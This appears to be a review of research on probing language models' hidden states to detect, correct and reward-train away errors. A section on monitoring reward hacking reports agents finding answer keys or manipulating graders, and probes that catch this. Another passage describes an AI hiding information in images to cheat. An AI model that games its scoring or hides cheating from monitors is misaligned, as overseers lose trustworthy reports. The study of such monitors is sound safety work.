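| Reason further if a text classifier doubts the answer | 85.6% | 70.6 |
| Reason further if the probe doubts the answer | 85.7% | 33.0 |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 |

The system with the probe reasoned at length on 29% of questions, while the one with the text classifier did so on 75%. Almost all of this benefit came from probing the model after it had finished its answer. The probe applied after the answer had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for the probe applied before it, and the settings that worked best on the development data did not use the earlier probe.

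The researchers also had the system pass a person its least certain answers, on 8.7% of the questions. This removed 32% of the wrong answers, reducing them from 14.3% to about 9.7% of all questions. Slightly more than half of the answers the person received were wrong.

These results come from a model that Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned to make its correctness easier to read. With new probes on the unchanged model, accuracy was 2.5 points lower on the medical exam and 5.5 points on a second medical test. A developer who can't alter the model should expect a smaller benefit.

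### Marking doubtful names, dates and citations

A single score for a whole answer is of little use in long texts, which often mix correct and invented details. Obeso and colleagues score every token as the model writes it, so a system can highlight a doubtful name before the sentence ends. For training, they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and when the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

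Often only part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be in the last two digits. A phrase's score is therefore the highest score of any token in it, and training rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in each invented phrase. The table shows the share of invented details that each method caught in Llama 3.3 70B's output, at a threshold that flagged 10% of supported details.

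| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe trained together with small changes to the model | 72% | 71% | 95% |

The probes' advantage over simple measures was largest in long text, where the simple measures did poorly. On trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. Trivia labels were also a poor substitute for long-text labels, since probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long ones.

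The probes also worked when one model read text that another had written, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal therefore can't depend mainly on the writing model's uncertainty as it generated the text. Larger models were better at detecting errors in other models' text, as expected if the signal comes from stored knowledge, though it could also come partly from a general sense of which details look invented.

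The method can miss false relations between real things. If a text attributes a real ruling to the wrong real judge, it contains no invented name to mark. The probes sometimes flag longer phrases of this kind, but Obeso and colleagues did not design them to.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production. Highlighting does less harm than stopping, because a reader still sees a correct answer that the system wrongly marked.

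### Stopping a reasoning model early

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and continue checking. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to decide whether the extra reasoning was needed. The researchers divided recorded reasoning at such words and had Google's Gemini extract and grade the intermediate answer in each part. The probe read the model's final layer at the end of each part, and reasoning stopped once the predicted chance of a correct answer passed a threshold.

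They tested early stopping with the probe on 500 MATH problems, using a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Without early stopping, the model was 88.6% accurate. A probe threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. At a similar number of tokens, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy, while a baseline that always stopped after a fixed number of intermediate answers reached about 82.5%.

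The comparison shows that stopping at different points for different problems works better than stopping at one fixed point, but not that the probe detects whether the intermediate answer is correct. A probe that only recognised easy problems would stop early on those and continue on hard ones, which should also beat the fixed baseline. Two more baselines would help, one that sets the stopping point from the problem's difficulty and one that stops when the same answer has appeared twice.

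The probe could also predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the paragraphs leading up to the answer, and rose to 79% at the end. The early accuracy must come from a forecast, while the later rise could reflect the answer itself.

The stopping threshold did not transfer to harder problems. A probe trained on MATH still had an AUC of 0.76 on AIME problems, but its probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points on MATH, so a predicted 85% chance of being right would be a poor reason to stop on AIME. The token counts also leave out the work of finding intermediate answers, which a live system would have to do while the model is still reasoning.

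### Choosing among several answers

When a model generates several answers to a question, a probe can select the one it scores highest. In experiments by Orgad and colleagues, selecting from 30 sampled answers per question this way raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 8 to 15 points.

Choosing between answers from different models brought a smaller gain. Alkiek and colleagues had four sizes of Qwen 3.5 answer every question, scored each answer with that model's own probe, and kept the one rated most likely to be correct. The table compares this method with always using the largest model and with a perfect chooser that picks a correct answer whenever at least one model gives one.

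| Test | Largest model alone | Highest probe score | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (clinical questions) | 88.4% | 89.7% | 95.3% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 74.7% | 73.6% | 86.3% |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 93.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |

The probes captured only a small part of the possible gain on MedQA and lowered accuracy on MedMCQA, and the system took more than twice as long. The researchers suggest that each probe's probabilities are sensible for its own model but not precise enough to compare models. A probe trained directly on pairs of answers to the same question might do better.

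### Checking claims without retrieval

A detector can also check claims that the model did not write, such as sentences from a website. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine collections of claims. Each method received only the claim, without the question or article it came from. Some claims came from human fact-checkers and others from templates or language models.

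Their own method, INTRA, does not rely on a single token or layer. At each layer it averages the hidden states hᵢ of the claim's tokens with the weights

αᵢ = exp(θ · hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ · hₖ)

Here θ is a list of numbers learned in training that gives more weight to tokens that help separate true claims from false ones. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a score, and a weighted sum combines the scores from the middle third of the layers. The researchers trained INTRA on one collection of claims, about subjects ranging from obscure to popular, and used the other eight only for testing. The table gives the average AUC over all nine.

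| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's text | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 0.714 | 0.587 | 0.733 |
| Asking the model for a verdict | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| Asking the model, with web search results | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 |

INTRA matched web search for Llama in about a twentieth of the computing time. For Ministral and Phi, search was clearly better, and INTRA barely improved on asking the model. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 without search, so using a stronger model helped more than reading the hidden states of a small one.

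This kind of fact-checking compares a claim with what the model has learned rather than with evidence. Text probability did worst on the rarest subjects and better on popular ones, as expected of a score driven by frequency. INTRA depended less on popularity, but neither method has information about events after training, and both may rate a falsehood as true if the training text often repeats it. INTRA is therefore better suited to choosing which claims to search for first than to replacing the search.

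### Monitoring for reward hacking

Similar probes can monitor how a model completes a task. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer key or manipulating the grader. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of recorded attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. Its definition is broad, covering copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests as well as more obvious cheating.

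Agents produce far too much text for people to review, and having a second language model read all of it is slow and expensive. Goodfire built a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic code examples and used it as a probe to monitor the models' hidden states during tasks. The company reports that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning missed. A probe alarm could pause a training run or reveal a task that can't be completed honestly.

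Reward hacking differs from factual error. A good reward-hacking probe should flag a solution copied from memory even when it is correct, whereas a correctness probe would miss it. If a genuine attempt gives a wrong answer, only the correctness probe should flag it. Success at detecting reward hacking is therefore not evidence that a model has checked its answer.

To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described computers built to perform well only on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These examples suggest that the direction represents the idea of cheating, not just a quirk of the synthetic code. But both texts only describe cheating, so a monitor also needs testing on models that mention a shortcut but decide not to take it.

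### The cost of a missed error

The same detector can be good enough for one use and unsafe for another, depending on what happens when it is wrong.

| Use | Result of a missed error | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering a search | The model answers without the sources it needed | An unnecessary search |
| Routing to a stronger model | The cheaper model's wrong answer stands | A higher bill |
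| Passing answers to a person | The user receives a wrong answer | The person reviews a correct answer |
| Marking details in a text | The reader may trust a false citation because it is unmarked | The reader doubts a true detail |
| Stopping reasoning early | A wrong intermediate answer becomes final | Extra tokens |
| Choosing among answers | The system picks a wrong answer, as it might have done anyway | The system passes over a correct answer |
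| Approving a claim as checked | A false claim gains authority | Someone checks a true claim again |
| Monitoring training for reward hacking | Training may reinforce the cheating | Someone inspects an honest attempt |

If an action costs A dollars and always prevents an error that would cost M dollars, it is worth taking when the chance of error exceeds A/M. A search that costs $1 and prevents a $10 mistake is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. If the mistake is a false citation in a court filing and costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Few detectors can distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 1% chance, so it is safer to check every citation.

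Even a weak signal can help rank answers, since using a detector with an AUC of 0.60 to choose between two answers beats choosing at random. Approving answers requires a much stronger signal. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, a detector has an AUC of 0.85, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. To keep the error rate among approved answers below 1%, the detector could approve only about 15% of the correct answers.

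Even that calculation is too optimistic if some errors come from strong false associations and score just like correct answers. A stricter threshold then removes these errors and correct answers at the same rate. Only a check that uses other information, such as consulting a source or redoing the computation, can separate them.

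## Using the signal to correct or train a model

Answers can be wrong for many reasons, and each needs a different fix. For example, one program may fail because a loop runs too long and another because it uses an unsuitable algorithm. A probe can give both the same low score, but the score doesn't identify what to change. Researchers have tried to correct the errors a probe detects by asking the model again, altering its hidden states, and training it on the probe's scores.

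### Asking again

Sun and colleagues used their arithmetic detector to decide which steps of a word problem the model should redo. When the detector flagged a step, they added a message straight after it, such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", followed by the same equation up to the equals sign. The model then wrote a new result for that step only.

The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of these were wrong. With the two best prompt wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected only 16. The other 22 flagged steps were right, and the model left them all unchanged with four of the five wordings, but it made one of them wrong with the most forceful wording.

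About half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the method repaired roughly 6% of the errors. It spoiled none of 22 correct steps, but the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. This uncertainty matters more when errors are rare. If only one flagged step in six were actually wrong, correcting 11.8% of the wrong steps would improve about 2% of all flagged steps, and spoiling 2.4% of the correct ones would cancel that gain. If asking again never spoiled a correct step, a system could ask again about every step, and the detector would only save time.

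The message gave the model a verdict but no new information, so the model probably ran into the same difficulty. Another of Sun and colleagues' probes could usually read the correct first digit, but they did not test giving that digit to the model. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a correctness probe to decide when a model should ask a teacher a question, and the teacher's reply can supply what the model lacks.

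### Steering toward "correct"

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model is running:

changed hidden state = h + αd

Here d is the direction, often a difference of means, and α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's label for a statement this way, but the model only had to choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE". To correct an answer, a model has to find the right one among many.

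A direction can detect every error without correcting any of them. In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 for programs that pass their tests and −1 for those that fail. The second is +1 if a loop runs one time too many, −1 if it runs one time too few, and 0 if it is right. If the two faults are equally common, passing programs average (1, 0) and failing ones average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction separates the programs perfectly, but adding it to a failing program's hidden state doesn't change the second number, so the fault remains.

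Miglani and colleagues tested steering on DiffuCoder, one of their code models, and measured how many of its programs passed.

| Direction added | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random (average of ten directions) | 42.9% |
| Toward "passing" | 38.8% |
| Toward "failing" | 29.8% |

Random directions of the same size did almost no harm, so this particular direction affects the code. But breaking a working program is easier than fixing a faulty one. In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when pushed toward "passing" and 5 when pushed toward "failing". It again solved 15 when the push toward "passing" was limited to the parts of the program it had not yet filled in.

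The researchers also fitted a new direction to make the tokens of known correct solutions more probable. With it, the model solved only 5 tasks, and 9 of its programs compiled, compared with 26 without steering. They suggest that a single direction averaged over many failures is too coarse to repair code, or that later layers undo the change.

Repairs can work better when they supply the missing information. Bertolazzi and colleagues corrected most of one model's missed arithmetic errors by moving information about the sum to an earlier layer. But even information from the right problem often fails. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the copied states recovered the answer for Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

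### Detection without correction

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They added a difference-of-means direction at one layer, just before the first word of the answer, and tried six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one.

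The probes were weak, with best AUCs ranging from 0.58 to 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own answer detected errors better than the probes did. The rate also stayed at exactly zero when the researchers sampled the answers at random, which is odd because sampling alone would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. The intervention or the scoring may not have worked as intended. Roy and colleagues limit their conclusion to steering at a single position and layer.

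Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written responses identified only 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The paper subtracts this detection rate from the AUC to get a gap of 53 percentage points, although the two measure different things. The 45% came from a keyword search of the responses, and a refined search raised it to 73%.

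The probe may have had an easier task than the model. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Labeling every doctor-written case hazardous would give an AUC of 0.83 without using the medical content. The probe already reached 0.954 at layer 3, which suggests that much of its signal could come from style.

Basu and colleagues then steered the model along the difference between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed.

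| Direction | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught minus missed | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Caught minus missed | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At the lowest of these strengths, steering was no better than random disturbance. Strong steering had a real benefit, but three-quarters of the missed hazards remained. These results cover only the hazardous cases. Strong steering could have made the model more likely to call any case urgent, which would correct missed hazards but also cause false alarms on harmless cases.

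### An earlier success

The main positive result is older. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their preferred setting, and changed the output of each:

new output = old output + ασθ

θ is the head's difference-of-means direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the strength of the change. They repeated the change for every token the model generated, whereas Roy and colleagues steered at only one position.

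Steering raised Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a combined score for truthful and informative answers. It raised LLaMA itself from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 31.2% when LLaMA was steered in a random direction. Showing LLaMA examples of good answers worked better than steering when both methods used the same small share of the questions (49.5% against 43.5%).

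Some of the gain came from caution, because the model replied "I have no comment" more often as the steering strength increased, and that reply counts as truthful. In Vicuna, another LLaMA model, steering raised truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Alpaca's accuracy at ranking a true answer above false ones rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. It should have risen more if steering had made the model much better at telling true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points on three other question sets.

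Steering may work well on TruthfulQA because many of the model's errors there repeat popular misconceptions, so a direction that makes the model more sceptical can improve many answers at once. Wrong answers to trivia questions have less in common with one another, and so do failing programs.

### Probes as training rewards

Unlike steering, training changes the model's weights and can teach it new habits. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses, each receives a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Checking facts on the web for every response would be slow and expensive, so *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used probes instead.

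They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label about 5 million details in answers by a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 12B. It found 23% of them unsupported. The researchers then trained four probes, which were small attention networks instead of linear classifiers. Training used them in three steps:

1. One probe finds the checkable details in an answer, and another estimates whether each is invented.
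2. For each flagged detail, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct it and writes a short passage doing so.
3. A third probe grades the corrections and a fourth grades the retractions. The grade becomes the reward if the passage is also readable and specific.

Corrections receive a higher reward than retractions, so training favors supplying the right fact when the model can. Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 to run, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

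On 999 new prompts, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table averages results from the paper's three training runs. When corrections were inserted, the system generated 32 passages for each flagged detail and used the probes to choose one.

| Version | Unsupported details per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
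| The same, counting repaired details and spoiled ones | 7.4 |

Training alone therefore reduced hallucinations by only 10%. The trained model made about as many claims as before, 63 per answer, so it had not just become less specific. The largest reduction came from inserting corrections, after which the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the study, reports that this effect reduced hallucinations by about 25% even without training.

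Training the model to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions, without rewards, gave an overall reduction of 39%. The rewards therefore seem to have helped, though the researchers evaluated only one run of the imitation method.

Fixing hallucinations remained harder than detecting them. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model replaced 22% of the caught hallucinations with the right fact, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

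Training also made the model retract correct details that the probes had wrongly flagged. It kept about 38% of these details before training and almost none afterwards, because the reward gave nothing for keeping a flagged detail, even a correct one. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly retracted a statement by writing that it knew of no such case. It then went on discussing the case and retracting what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

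### Whether the probes stayed accurate

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states. This setup didn't show whether the probes would still work on the trained model.

Based on the paper's counts, the probes that find invented details caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after, and about 88% of their alarms on the trained model were correct. But training did not use their scores as a reward. It did use the scores of the probes that graded corrections and retractions, so training was a harder test of those probes. The researchers used them to choose the best of 32 passages, based on hidden states from either the frozen copy or the trained model. The chosen passages supplied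 the right fact for 23% of the flagged errors in both cases, and properly retracted 32% or 33%.

These checks show that the probes remained useful after 360 training steps. Goodfire calls this "only a first data point", and longer training could give a different result. The evaluation relied on Gemini, which had also labelled the probes' training data. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but any mistake Gemini makes consistently could affect both the reward and the measured improvement.

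### When the score becomes the goal

A score that predicts correctness in ordinary text may stop doing so once training rewards high scores. Suppose a model has to correct an obscure person's birthplace. It names the right small town 40% of the time and a wrong but famous city 60%. If a probe gives the town 0.5 and the city 0.8, the average score is 0.68. Training can raise this to 0.80 by making the model always name the city, which reduces its accuracy from 40% to zero.

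A signal driven by frequency would produce this result. Even a probe that partly measures correctness could produce it if familiar wording raises the score more than the right fact does. The risk is greatest for errors that come from strong false associations. Probes often score these errors like correct answers.

In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own written ratings of its corrections as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. The weakness of those ratings helps to explain the increase. In a later comparison, the system chose among 256 attempts to fix each flagged error, and it picked a successful one only 22% of the time using the written ratings, compared with 34% using the probes.

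The fall in hallucinations suggests that the final probes did more than reward familiar text, at least over a short training run, but the study did not test this directly. Researchers could check whether the names in the model's corrections became better known after training, and whether its corrections about obscure people became more accurate. If the names became better known but accuracy did not improve, the reward would be favouring familiarity.

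Keeping a check outside the model limits the problem. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards similar hidden states only among correct solutions, so a wrong answer with similar hidden states should not earn that reward. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a checker that uses more compute when a probe is uncertain. That would catch some doubtful claims, but a false claim that the probe scores highly would still earn a reward, so the checker would also need to examine a random sample of high-scoring claims.
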